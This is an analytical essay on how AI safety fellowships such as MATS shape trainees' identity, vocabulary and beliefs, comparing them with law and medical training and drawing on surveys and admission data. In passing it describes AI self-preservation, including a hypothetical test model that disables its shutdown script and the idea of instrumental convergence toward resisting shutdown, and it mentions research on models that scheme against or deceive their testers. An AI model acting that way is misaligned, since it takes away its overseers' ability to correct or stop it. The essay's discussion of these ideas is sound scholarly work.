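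The interviewer's written summary, Rodriguez (2026), gives a sample size of about 80. In the interview, Greenberg said the number varied from about 60 to 110 by question, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway. Respondents were mostly between 25 and 45 and had typically worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent chose six psychological challenges from a list. Burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%) were common, and 52% said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

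The survey provides little evidence about AI safety in particular, because its headline figures combine people working on different causes. In an undated appeal for respondents, apparently for the same survey, Clearer Thinking invited people working on climate change, animal welfare, global health and several other problems as well as AI. It also told them that the subject was psychological challenges, so people who had some were more likely to reply. Even if the 80 respondents had been a random sample, the true share who had considered cutting back or leaving could easily be 11 percentage points higher or lower.

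It is also unclear whether working on a possible catastrophe causes the strain. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the survey with surveys of young academics, about half of whom had considered leaving because of their mental health. Another objected that academics suffer from poor pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. But many people in AI safety also move from one short fellowship or grant to the next. The surveys used different questions, so they can't show which group is worse off, but job insecurity could explain a good deal of the strain in both.

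The most interesting result about identity is that 60% of respondents reported imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough or of having got in by mistake. Most of them have jobs or funding, and their colleagues treat them as members of the field, but they don't fully see themselves that way, so their professional identity is in a sense only half formed. They clearly care about belonging, though, because people who were less invested in the job would have less reason to worry about deserving it.

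Difficulty switching off is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the role has become part of the person or just that she has too much to do. Greenberg suggested that people may also compete for admiration by working the hardest, and Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, admitted that she partly wanted others to admire how hard she worked. If that is common, overwork is part of the field's hidden curriculum, and fellows can learn to work on Sundays by seeing people they look up to do it, without being told to.

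### How the community recognises its members

At Princeton in 2022, Ahmed and four colleagues began to study the AI safety community. Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they started with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to see who worked on AI safety. The fund collapsed when his company went bankrupt later that year, but the community kept growing.

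Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce each other. For instance, a student might get career advice that leads her to a forum, join a debate there about when AI will surpass human abilities, and then enter an essay competition on the same question. By the time she applies for a fellowship, she has practised the role for a year and some of the people reading her application know her name.

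Many recruits were alike before any program trained them. Ahmed told the podcast that most came from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They had often read the same books, such as *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. This shared reading gives recruits common ground from the first day, so a fellowship may seem to do more to create a common identity than it does.

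The paper also notes that people often present AI safety as the opponent of "AI ethics", the researchers and activists who focus on present harms such as biased software. Having a rival group can strengthen members' sense of who they are, although the paper doesn't test whether this rivalry does.

Ahmed is a critic of the field. She told the podcast that universities and other institutions had quickly fallen for "hype" about AI risk. By May 2025 she was warning of an "epistemic monoculture", according to a talk announcement, the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). She also planned to share early findings from interviews with people who work on alignment, or making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Those interviews could reveal more about individuals than the 2024 paper does.

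*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, gives the example of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers. To join, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

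Patients accept someone with a medical licence as a doctor even if they have never met her. An AI safety researcher gets most of her recognition from other people in the field, and her parents may have only a vague idea of what she does. Her professional identity may therefore be more likely than a doctor's to weaken if she moves away from her colleagues.

AI safety trainees get a fair chance to try out the role. They run their own experiments, a responsibility that Becker's students in Kansas lacked, and can publish the results online without waiting for a journal. But the field has nothing much like the white coat ceremony. Although getting into a fellowship as selective as MATS may feel like an initiation, fellows make no public promise when they accept a place.

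### What close ties cost and what they save

According to Transformer, a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism funds many of the programs that train researchers, including MATS and ARENA. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Most safety researchers in the Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or romantic partners in their own office or at one of the big AI companies. Transformer is concerned that people in such a small community may mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas will dominate.

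The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand AI models by studying their internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the opinions of grantmakers and of leaders at the AI company Anthropic. But Hendrycks is a prominent member of the field himself, and he said this openly. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind also announced that it was pulling back from some of this work. Both the criticism and the pullback would have been unlikely if everyone in AI safety thought alike.

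Transformer also quotes researchers who study claims that AI systems scheme, or secretly work against the people who run them. They warn that most of these claims come from a small, close-knit group whose members already expect very powerful AI soon and may read too much into what they see. They compare this group to the scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. The researchers still take the risk of scheming seriously.

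People in the field defend close ties mainly because they save time. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Both are probably right about speed. But a leader who picks people he knows will also tend to pick people who already fit in, so the team's shared outlook will come more from selection than from anything the team does together.

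Other professions are also close-knit. Transformer notes that academics marry each other so often that there is a name, the "two-body problem", for a couple's struggle to find jobs at the same university. It also says that a tight network is unsurprising in a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade. Academia differs from AI safety, though, because academics normally have to send their work to reviewers outside their circle. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

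This may be changing. Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, and new fellows may know fewer people in the field than earlier ones did.

### Belonging without believing

Many people accept the AI risk view without wanting to join the field. Most of the Harvard audience thought extinction or permanent disempowerment quite likely, and some of them presumably kept studying other subjects, such as biology. The Generator resident gives the example of a parent who agrees that the risk is real but rejects the way of life that sometimes goes with that belief, and thinks her child is crazy to drop out of university over it.

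People can also belong to the AI safety community without sharing its common beliefs. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers quoted by Transformer, explained in 2024 why some academics who study language had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." An academic who joins for those reasons may attend the same events as other members and do valuable work while thinking that talk of extinction is exaggerated.

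Identity and belief can still affect each other. Someone who feels at home in a group may gradually adopt its opinions, as Lofland and Stark's converts did. Or a fellow who already worries about AI may start to feel at home only because he has met people who share his worry. A shared identity might even make it easier for members to change their minds, if the group admires people who do so in public.

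The difference between the two matters most when a belief weakens. Suppose two researchers lower their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from 30% to 5%. One has never treated the job as part of who she is, and she takes a better-paid position at an ordinary software company. The other lives with three colleagues and met his girlfriend at a fellowship. He stays, and finds other reasons to think the work is worthwhile. In a survey of where graduates work, he would count as evidence that the training had a lasting effect.

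## Does learning the vocabulary mean adopting the worldview?

AI safety programs also teach people specialist vocabulary. A fellow who had never heard of "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) may use the phrase every day by the end of the summer. She may pick it up without noticing, as a colleague of the Constellation residents picked up other people's gestures and speaking rhythm.

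People can learn a vocabulary without adopting the beliefs behind it, as an atheist does who can explain what a sacrament is. But a vocabulary can change which facts people notice and leave out, and this might then change their beliefs. Recordings from law schools show professors redirecting students' attention in this way. The evidence that beliefs change as a result is much weaker.

### How law students learn to retell a dispute

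In *Inside the Law School Classroom* (2007), Elizabeth Mertz, an anthropologist and law professor, describes the research behind her book *The Language of Law School*. Her team taped a whole semester of Contracts, a standard first-year course, at eight American law schools: three elite, two regional and three local. She chose the first semester because that is when students first have to change how they talk about conflict. She compares it to the anatomy lab, where medical students learn to look at a body with detachment.

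New students usually start with the people in a case and what happened to them. When one professor asked a student for the arguments on each side, she began by saying that the plaintiff was a young man. The professor interrupted with a joke and told her to give only the arguments. The plaintiff wanted the cost of finishing a job, while the defendant wanted to pay only for the loss in value.

The American Bar Foundation's *The Language of Law School* (2007), which summarizes research the foundation supported, gives another example. An entertainer had sued a plastic surgeon, claiming that he had disfigured her. The professor asked a student how the case had reached the appeal court. The student started to describe the patient, then said that the surgeon disagreed with the damages. The professor asked four times before the student said, "It was appealed."

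Linguists call it "uptake" when a teacher builds the next question on a student's answer. Mertz found little uptake in the classic Socratic method, in which a professor teaches by questioning students. When a professor passes over the patient's story and repeats the question, students learn that what matters is which court decided the case, by what procedure and under which rule, rather than the story. Professors taught the same lesson in all eight classes, including one where the professor mostly lectured, asking questions and then answering them.

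The legal analysis largely leaves out morality and social context. Professors sometimes let students discuss them afterward, but accepted guesses about how society works from the same students whom they corrected on the exact words of a legal test. According to the American Bar Foundation, Mertz calls the result a "closed linguistic system" because it can absorb any social detail without changing its core assumptions. She also sees benefits, since lawyers need a common language and abstract categories that treat everyone alike can protect people from prejudice. She would keep the method but have professors also teach its limits.

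The eight classes were not a random sample, though a Carnegie Foundation team that visited 16 law schools came to similar conclusions. More importantly, the recordings show what professors asked for but not what students believed afterwards. The Wisconsin class that Erlanger and Klegon studied learned a narrower idea of legal skill while their politics barely changed, so students can probably reason in legal categories and keep their own opinions.

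Professors in these classrooms often invented lines for the parties to a case, which made a roofing company seem to have been thinking about legal strategy from the start. This habit may matter more in AI safety, where a researcher might explain a danger by saying, as the AI, "If they switch me off, I'll fail at my task." A newcomer who hears this often enough may get used to imagining AI systems with plans before she has considered whether any will have them.

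### How practice changes what counts as evidence

The American anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied witches and ritual magicians in southern England in the 1980s. In *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989), she describes "interpretive drift", a gradual change in how people interpret events as they take up a new practice, which can happen without their deciding to believe anything. Suppose a newcomer joins in a ritual for a sick friend, who then recovers. At first she calls it a coincidence. After a year of rituals, she knows the symbols, has heard about many such recoveries and has words for why a ritual sometimes fails. She now sees the next recovery as evidence that magic works but doesn't count the next failure as evidence against it.

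Luhrmann arrived as a sceptic, but *Do Ideas Create Realities?*, The American Conservative's review of the book, reports that she began to think in magical terms and was astonished by how apt tarot cards seemed. Prior belief can't explain this change in a sceptic. She still rejected magic, in large part because "I stood to lose credibility and career by adherence". Her case therefore also suggests that career concerns can stop a person from adopting a worldview, whereas an AI safety fellow's job prospects may speed up the process.

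Drift toward a field's worldview isn't always a mistake. A medical student who learns to hear a heart murmur starts to treat a sound she used to ignore as evidence, and a scan can show if she is wrong. Judgements in AI safety can be only partly tested. Suppose a model in a test disables the script that would have shut it down. Someone new to the field might see a bug, while someone with a few months of training might see an early sign of something dangerous. More experiments could show whether the behaviour is reliable and what causes it, but they couldn't settle what a much more capable system would do.

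### What "instrumental convergence" commits a speaker to

The trained observer would probably call the model's behaviour instrumental convergence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey by Severin Field, defines this as the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objectives. "Instrumental" means useful for achieving something else, and "convergence" means that different goals lead to the same subgoals. An AI system that aims to cure malaria and one that aims to maximise a shop's profits would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could achieve its aim if someone switched it off. Both might therefore try to gain resources and stay switched on, though nobody gave them those goals.

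The term covers only one step in a longer argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, summarise that argument as follows. As AI systems become more capable, they will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, for instance because the systems converge on accumulating resources. A speaker can accept the step without the rest:

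| Claim | Must someone who says that instrumental convergence is real accept it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system could have a goal and choose steps toward it | Yes |
| Some steps, such as gaining resources, help with many different goals | Yes |
| A system able to work this out will tend to take those steps | Yes |
| Companies will build AI systems with long-term goals of their own | No |
| The tendency will be strong enough to overcome training and safeguards | No |
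| People won't be able to stop such a system | No |
| The result could be a catastrophe, and preventing it deserves priority | No |

A sceptic can therefore use the term comfortably. She might say that instrumental convergence would be a serious problem in a machine with open-ended goals, but that a chatbot has no such goals and nobody needs to build a machine that does. Or she might grant that an AI assistant would get more done with more computing power, but reply that an employee would also get more done with a bigger budget, and that most employees ask for the money and accept the decision. She could even reject the first three claims and still use the term to say what she is rejecting.

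The risk is that people stop stating the conditions. Colleagues who all expect AI systems to have long-term goals don't need to say "if it has long-term goals" each time. A newcomer who only hears the term in conversations about catastrophe may learn all seven claims together, without hearing an argument for the last four.

### Who knows the term, and who is worried

Field asked AI experts how well they knew this term and others, and how far they agreed with statements about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where he was a fellow. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

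Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, compared with 47% for the "AI alignment problem", and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at all, but the paper's results contradict this.

People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field concludes that unfamiliarity and low concern are strongly linked, which overstates the result.

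Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research more than they disagree with it. If so, learning the concept would make more people worry. This is possible, but his own experiment gives it little support. He randomly assigned people one of four short readings, three of them warnings about AI or technology in general and one an ordinary news article. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. None of the readings was a course in AI safety concepts, either.

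The influence could also run the other way. Someone who is already worried about AI has a reason to read about it, and will eventually come across the term.

Something else could also cause both the knowledge of the vocabulary and the worry. A person who joins an AI safety fellowship may pick up both from her colleagues. An interest in speculating about far-off technology might also draw people to the literature and to its conclusions. At most about ten of those surveyed were AI safety researchers, mostly from the ERA fellowship, but they knew the terms far better than the rest and were much more worried. That group alone could account for much of the weak correlation. Calculating the correlation among only the academics would be a better test, and surveying the same people again a year later would help to show whether the vocabulary or the worry came first.

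The survey does show that knowing a term and holding the associated belief don't always go together. Of the people who knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 29% still agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. That 29% is only about seven people, but they had learned the term and kept the opinion that the concept is supposed to undermine. Meanwhile, 51% of all respondents thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in advanced AI. Many of them must have believed something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

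### A narrower meaning for "AI safety"

Newcomers can miss the special meaning of an ordinary word more easily than that of a technical term, because they think they already know the word. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people in the field often say they mean one thing by "AI safety" but use it to mean another. The stated meaning covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, so it would include work on biased software, privacy and misinformation. In practice, many researchers and organisations use the phrase mainly for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause.

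Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is a set of examples. The AI Alignment Forum says it was created above all because powerful AI might pose the greatest risk civilization has faced. A well-known guide to the field uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. These examples show that the narrow meaning is common among prominent sources, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini didn't count how often people use each meaning.

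They think the narrow meaning partly serves to exclude some researchers from the field. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on an existing model, and only one presents its results as a step toward controlling future systems. Under the narrow meaning, only that team is doing AI safety, and its members probably already accept the AI risk view. The field can end up agreeing without anyone changing their mind, because researchers who describe the same work differently don't count as members.

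A defender of the narrow meaning could say that extinction would be so much worse than other harms that it needs its own field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophe would still take priority under the broad meaning if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. They also point out that the two kinds of harm can have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both.

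The effect on a trainee could resemble what Mertz saw in law schools. The trainee may care about biased hiring software as much as before, but stop bringing it up because it isn't what her colleagues mean by safety.

### What jargon is good for, and when it carries belief

Survey questions in plain words can also be hard to interpret. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but it's unclear what the people who hold both think about the risks.

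Technical terms let people find exactly where they disagree. Suppose Priya expects an AI catastrophe and Tom doesn't. If they argue about whether machines will "turn evil", they may end up discussing only films about killer robots. But if both know what instrumental convergence is, they may find within a few minutes that they agree about it, and that Tom just doubts anyone will build systems with long-term goals. They can then look for evidence on that question. A program that taught its vocabulary for this purpose, along with the best objections to each term, would follow Mertz's advice to law professors.

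An organiser could test whether the vocabulary itself changes beliefs by randomly dividing newcomers into two groups and teaching both the same arguments, one group with the field's terms and the other in plain English. Everyone would then take a test of how well they understood the arguments, estimate the chance of a catastrophe and interpret the same ambiguous record of a model's behaviour. If both groups understood the arguments equally well, but the group that learned the terms gave higher estimates and saw more danger in the record, the vocabulary itself would have affected their beliefs. The federal judges who studied economics changed both their language and their votes, but without a comparison like this, nobody can tell whether the new language influenced how they voted.

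## What do mentors pass on besides research skill?

An AI safety fellow probably learns much of the field's vocabulary from her mentor. She also watches her mentor decide which problems are worth a summer's work, which results are exciting and which objections deserve an answer. In this way, a mentor could pass on beliefs about the chance of a catastrophe without ever talking about it.

Researchers have studied this kind of learning closely in medicine. Their work gives good reason to think that trainees copy some of what they see senior people do, but there is less evidence about how much trainees' values change. A few MATS alumni have described absorbing the outlook of experienced researchers, but we can't tell from their remarks how common this is.

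### What senior doctors teach without meaning to

The sociologist Frederic Hafferty brought the idea of a hidden curriculum into the study of medical schools in 1994. He distinguished it from both the formal curriculum and an informal one, which is what people teach each other in everyday contact (Parra Larrotta, Hernández Rincón and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education*). For example, a junior doctor's tip about explaining a risk to a frightened patient is part of the informal curriculum, while a timetable that allows three minutes for each consent form is part of the hidden one.

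*What do we transfer in case discussions?* (Witman, 2013) describes how much doctors can teach in a single meeting. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, presents a patient to senior colleagues, who respond mostly with questions. Some are tests to which the senior doctor already knows the answer. Others are disguised criticism. "Did you consider performing a puncture?" may mean that the resident should have performed one. Senior doctors also criticise each other indirectly so that nobody loses face, and a resident who listens can learn that doctors don't openly find fault with colleagues.

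Senior doctors may show approval by saying only "Okay, next." Residents also see which cases make the specialists sit up straight, who talks most and which arguments settle a disagreement. They may hear senior doctors speak dismissively of official guidelines. One resident said that even when he could answer a question, he felt he had made an important mistake by not raising the point before anyone asked.

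An AI safety mentor could have a similar effect without intending it. Suppose she asks ten questions when a fellow reports that a model deceived its testers, but says "fine, next" when he reports that it behaved well. He will soon learn to bring her results that show deception. This is a guess based on Witman's description. Her article has no methods section and doesn't test whether residents' values changed.

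Brown, Coker and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Hidden Curriculum’s Impact on Medical Students*, interviewed 39 students in small groups and 14 teachers individually at Hull York Medical School in England. Students said they copied senior doctors to some degree. One had noticed that people who wanted to join the surgical society put on a certain persona and were more accepted. Another had never considered orthopaedic surgery because, from how people talked about it, she thought girls didn't become orthopaedic surgeons. A teacher worried that students may conclude that behaving appallingly is how to get to the top, because some very senior doctors do so and nobody in the organisation can hold them to account.

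Students also resisted these influences. One said that if they saw a doctor be abrupt with a patient, they would think about how to do better. The same student said people can usually recognise a bad example, but a classmate replied, "Not if you've got bad judgement." Another said that hearing so often that the school was good at producing general practitioners (GPs) "made me want to be the exact opposite".

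Brown and colleagues conclude that a school can drive students away from an identity by pushing it on them. That is plausible, but the study didn't follow the students to see which specialties they chose. The student who rejected general practice also promised to do "something better". That student seems to have noticed and resisted the school's message while still absorbing another from medicine's hidden curriculum, that specialists rank above GPs.

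Parra Larrotta and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on the subject. Of these, 27 reported at least one benefit and 17 reported at least one harm. The most common benefit was forming a professional identity (12 papers), followed by ethical development (7). The harms included reinforcing hierarchy (6), stress or emotional detachment (5), and a gap between what teachers said and what they did (5).

These counts show that role models can influence students for better or worse, but not by how much. The reviewers set out to exclude quantitative research, accepted opinion pieces and didn't use a standard tool to grade the papers' quality. Because they searched for papers labelled with both "hidden curriculum" and "professionalism", they could easily have missed a study that looked for such effects and found none.

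### The mentor's powers at MATS

A medical student usually meets many senior doctors, few of whom had any say in her admission. A MATS fellow works with one mentor or a small team who helped choose her and can affect what she does next. The middle column of the table below is inferred from research on medicine, not from findings about MATS.

| What the mentor does | Outlook it could pass on | What limits the effect |
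|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | What sort of person belongs in the field | MATS screens applicants first, and applicants choose which mentors to apply to |
| Sets or approves the project | Which dangers are worth studying | Some mentors leave most of the choice to the fellow |
| Rates the fellow and endorses an extension | What counts as good work, and how committed a researcher should be | Other reviewers also judge the work |
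| May write a reference | Which opinions are safe to express | Employers want people who can work independently |

Mentors differ greatly in how much they control fellows' projects. On MATS's page for autumn 2026, the mentors of a group working on cybersecurity tests say they will assign the direction and leave the tactics to fellows. A biosecurity mentor offers fellows wide latitude, subject to the mentor's agreement. In the group run by researchers at Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, fellows can pitch their own, and everyone has about a week to try ideas out before stating a preference. The primary mentor is usually whoever pitched the project, and has the main say on key milestones. A former fellow writes in *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* that some mentors mostly want engineers to run their experiments, while others want people more like research assistants, who help develop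 their ideas.

A fellow's project may influence her beliefs more than anything her mentor says. Suppose two fellows arrive equally worried about AI. One spends 12 weeks testing whether models secretly work against their users, and the other studies how to stockpile protective masks for a pandemic. By the end, the first has seen dozens of examples of models behaving deceptively, or has looked hard for them and found few. Either way, her estimate of the danger from deceptive models will probably change more than the other fellow's, even if neither mentor tried to persuade anyone.

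### Ratings, extensions and references

MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment", which presumably means how far a fellow shares the program's goals. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single underlying factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings in each of four cohorts. If the ratings were unrelated, the figure would not be much above 25%.

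MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a good impression of someone in one respect raises her ratings in others. Mentors might therefore overrate the skill of fellows who share their outlook. But the ratings would also be correlated if the most skilled fellows learned more about AI safety and came to care more about it. The figures can't show whether mentors mark down a fellow who does excellent work for doubting the mission.

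Applications predict little of how mentors later rate fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that they predicted 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, each with fewer than 70 fellows. MATS attributes much of the rest to factors such as the project and the fit between mentor and fellow. Fit could include many things, such as compatible working hours or similar opinions about extinction.

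A fellow who wants to stay for the extension needs her mentor's endorsement and must pass a double-blind review of her work (MATS, 2026). About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, so mentors probably don't withhold endorsements often, and the pressure to please them may be mild.

A mentor's reference may matter more. In MATS's interviews with hiring managers and others, the strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate or having a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because, as one complaint went, every professor calls their students brilliant.

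Applicants with references from inside the field are also more likely to get into MATS. Among applicants for summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of those with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Applicants with such referees may simply have been more experienced. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at an earlier cohort and found that such references didn't improve predictions of mentors' later ratings beyond what MATS's central reviewers' scores already predicted, though the comparison covered only 59 fellows.

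A trainee who knows how much a reference counts has a reason to stay on good terms with her mentor. She might keep quiet about a disagreement, or express more enthusiasm for the mentor's ideas than she feels. Bliss's law students came to believe some of what they repeated to interviewers, and the same could happen to her.

However, employers told MATS that they wanted evidence of independence, and some complained that three-month projects were too short to show whether a researcher could work well without close supervision. A fellow who echoes her mentor might therefore get a worse reference than one who argues with her mentor intelligently.

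Employers also look for "research taste", the ability to recognise promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Mentors will find it hard to teach this without also teaching their own outlook on AI risk. A mentor who thinks that AI systems will soon deceive their developers will see choosing a project on deception as good taste, while one who thinks this unlikely may see the project as a waste of time. Both could train fellows well by their own standards, but their fellows could leave with quite different ideas about what the main dangers are.

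In a 2023 post, MATS listed the concern that fellows might defer to their mentors and fail to examine important assumptions. It had by then also introduced support staff whose work it kept separate from evaluation, partly so that fellows could raise issues they would not take to their mentor. Today, the research managers who support fellows also work with the mentors and track fellows' progress, so some fellows may be less willing to confide in them.

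Some deference to mentors is sensible, because a newcomer can't check every assumption behind a project in 12 weeks and an experienced researcher will often be right. But a year later, the newcomer may forget which of her beliefs she adopted from her mentor without checking.

### What alumni say made the difference

MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 confirms that references matter. In it, 32 alumni named skill, 21 named a mentor's reference and 13 named one-to-one support from staff. These figures don't match MATS's summary, where it wrote that connections and the résumé dominate the list and that alumni named skill less often than the effects of networks and credentials.

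Skill came first and connections third, so the claim about what dominates is wrong. Networks and credentials outnumber skill only if the résumé, connections and references are added together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill. Some people gave more than one answer, so those 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people.

It's also unclear how many people the figures cover. MATS reports 123 respondents but gives a sample of 106 in its notes on method, so the share who named a mentor's reference was either 17% or 20%. The discrepancy is hard to resolve because MATS doesn't appear to have published the survey separately.

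MATS treats the results as an upper limit on the program's benefits because successful alumni were probably the most eager to reply. A fellow who argued with her mentor, got no reference and left the field probably didn't reply, although her experience would be the most useful evidence of what happens to fellows who disagree with their mentors.

An earlier MATS survey, in 2024, covered alumni of its first four programs, when MATS was smaller. The 72 respondents made up 46% of those alumni. Of the respondents, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. 49% said MATS had helped their job applications by improving their skills, and 38% by giving them something to show employers.

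One of them said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". The example this person gave, an understanding of the transformer (the design behind most language models), was technical knowledge rather than an outlook. Another described picking up knowledge of the field from seminars, peers and conversations at parties, and found it hard to credit anyone in particular. A third expected that being in the community would make them more likely to direct major life decisions toward AI safety. One person had a slightly negative experience and came away feeling out of place in the field.

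If the second person's experience was typical, mentors may be only one of many influences. MATS reports that fellows interviewed or surveyed about the 2024 extension similarly said they had learned about "safety language and culture" in the main program, without attributing this to mentors in particular.

### Mentors who disagree with each other

The summer 2026 program had about 100 mentors, and they don't agree about which research is worth doing. The autumn program includes researchers who look for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, study scheming in existing models, or write detailed scenarios of the next few years. If every fellow adopted her mentor's opinions, the fellows would leave disagreeing about a lot.

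MATS has tried to widen the range of research its mentors do. When it chose mentors for winter 2024–25, advisers rated the candidates out of 10, and MATS accepted those who scored 7 or more. To diversify the research, it also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7, partly because it suspected that its advisers were biased. It had earlier planned to make interpretability less dominant.

Mentors also differ in the kinds of people they look for. According to MATS (2026), interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skill, while mentors working on control and oversight of AI systems valued software engineering and social skills. Fellows may therefore have no single type of person to imitate.

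Fellows probably spread these disagreements among themselves, since they share an office, meals and housing. A fellow whose mentor is convinced interpretability is the best approach may have dinner with someone whose mentor thinks it will never work. Hearing both views could keep her from deferring too much to her mentor, just as working under several consultants lets a medical student compare them.

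But mentors who disagree about research can still agree that reducing the risks from AI is urgent. MATS describes it as one of the world's most urgent problems, and people who reject that idea seldom have a reason to become mentors. Similarly, the two seminaries that Carroll studied taught different ideals of ministry to students who all believed in God. Because the mentors argue so much about everything else, a fellow may come to treat their shared belief as settled. Their agreement would be stronger evidence for the belief if MATS had chosen mentors without regard to their interest in AI risk.

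### Finding out whether fellows adopt their mentors' views

MATS could measure a mentor's influence by asking mentors and fellows the same questions on the first and last days, such as how likely a catastrophe is and which research would do most to prevent one. It could then check whether fellows' answers moved toward their own mentor's more than toward other mentors'. Agreement on the last day would be weak evidence of influence by itself, because fellows and mentors may already agree when they start. Fellows apply to mentors whose work appeals to them, and MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors more often ranked applicants whose ordering of AI risks was close to a reference ordering.

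Suppose a fellow arrives thinking the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, while her mentor says 60% and the other mentors average 30%. If she finishes near 30%, the wider community or the news may have influenced her. If she finishes near 60%, and other fellows also move toward their own mentors' views, the mentors are a more likely cause. However, mentors might pick fellows who are already moving toward their views. MATS could rule this out by randomly assigning fellows who would suit two mentors equally well.

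The same test would work for doctoral students, who spend years with a supervisor and may depend even more on the supervisor's reference. For both groups, researchers should repeat the questions a few years later, when trainees no longer need the reference and have less reason to agree out of politeness.

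## Are AI safety graduates persuaded in training, or chosen because they already agree?

Training and selection probably both contribute to graduates' views, but nobody has measured how much each does. MATS's admission data for summer 2026 suggest some selection by outlook, and most graduates of a student program in 2022 said it had made AI safety seem more important to them. But BlueDot, MATS and the university fellowships don't appear to have published what the same participants believed before and after training.

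### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS admitted fellows in three stages. Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A language model then scored the remaining applications against set criteria. Those who passed applied to particular mentors or groups of mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

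| Point in the process | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS says about 600 people advanced based on the score. The total number who advanced was higher, at least partly because some applicants got through in other ways, such as by doing very well on a coding test.

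For empirical research, which mostly means experiments on AI models, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 for applicants whose experience was directly relevant to the research they had applied to do, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants both score 8 out of 10 for research skill before this adjustment, but one has studied how language models deceive people and the other has studied protein folding. The first gets 4.0 points for research and the second 2.4. To catch up, the second would have to score about 4.6 points out of 10 higher on technical ability.

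The multiplier doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but it can indirectly favour people who are already worried about AI, because those who have done AI safety research are probably more worried than those who have studied proteins. It can also favour a security engineer with no opinion about extinction if her work matches the project.

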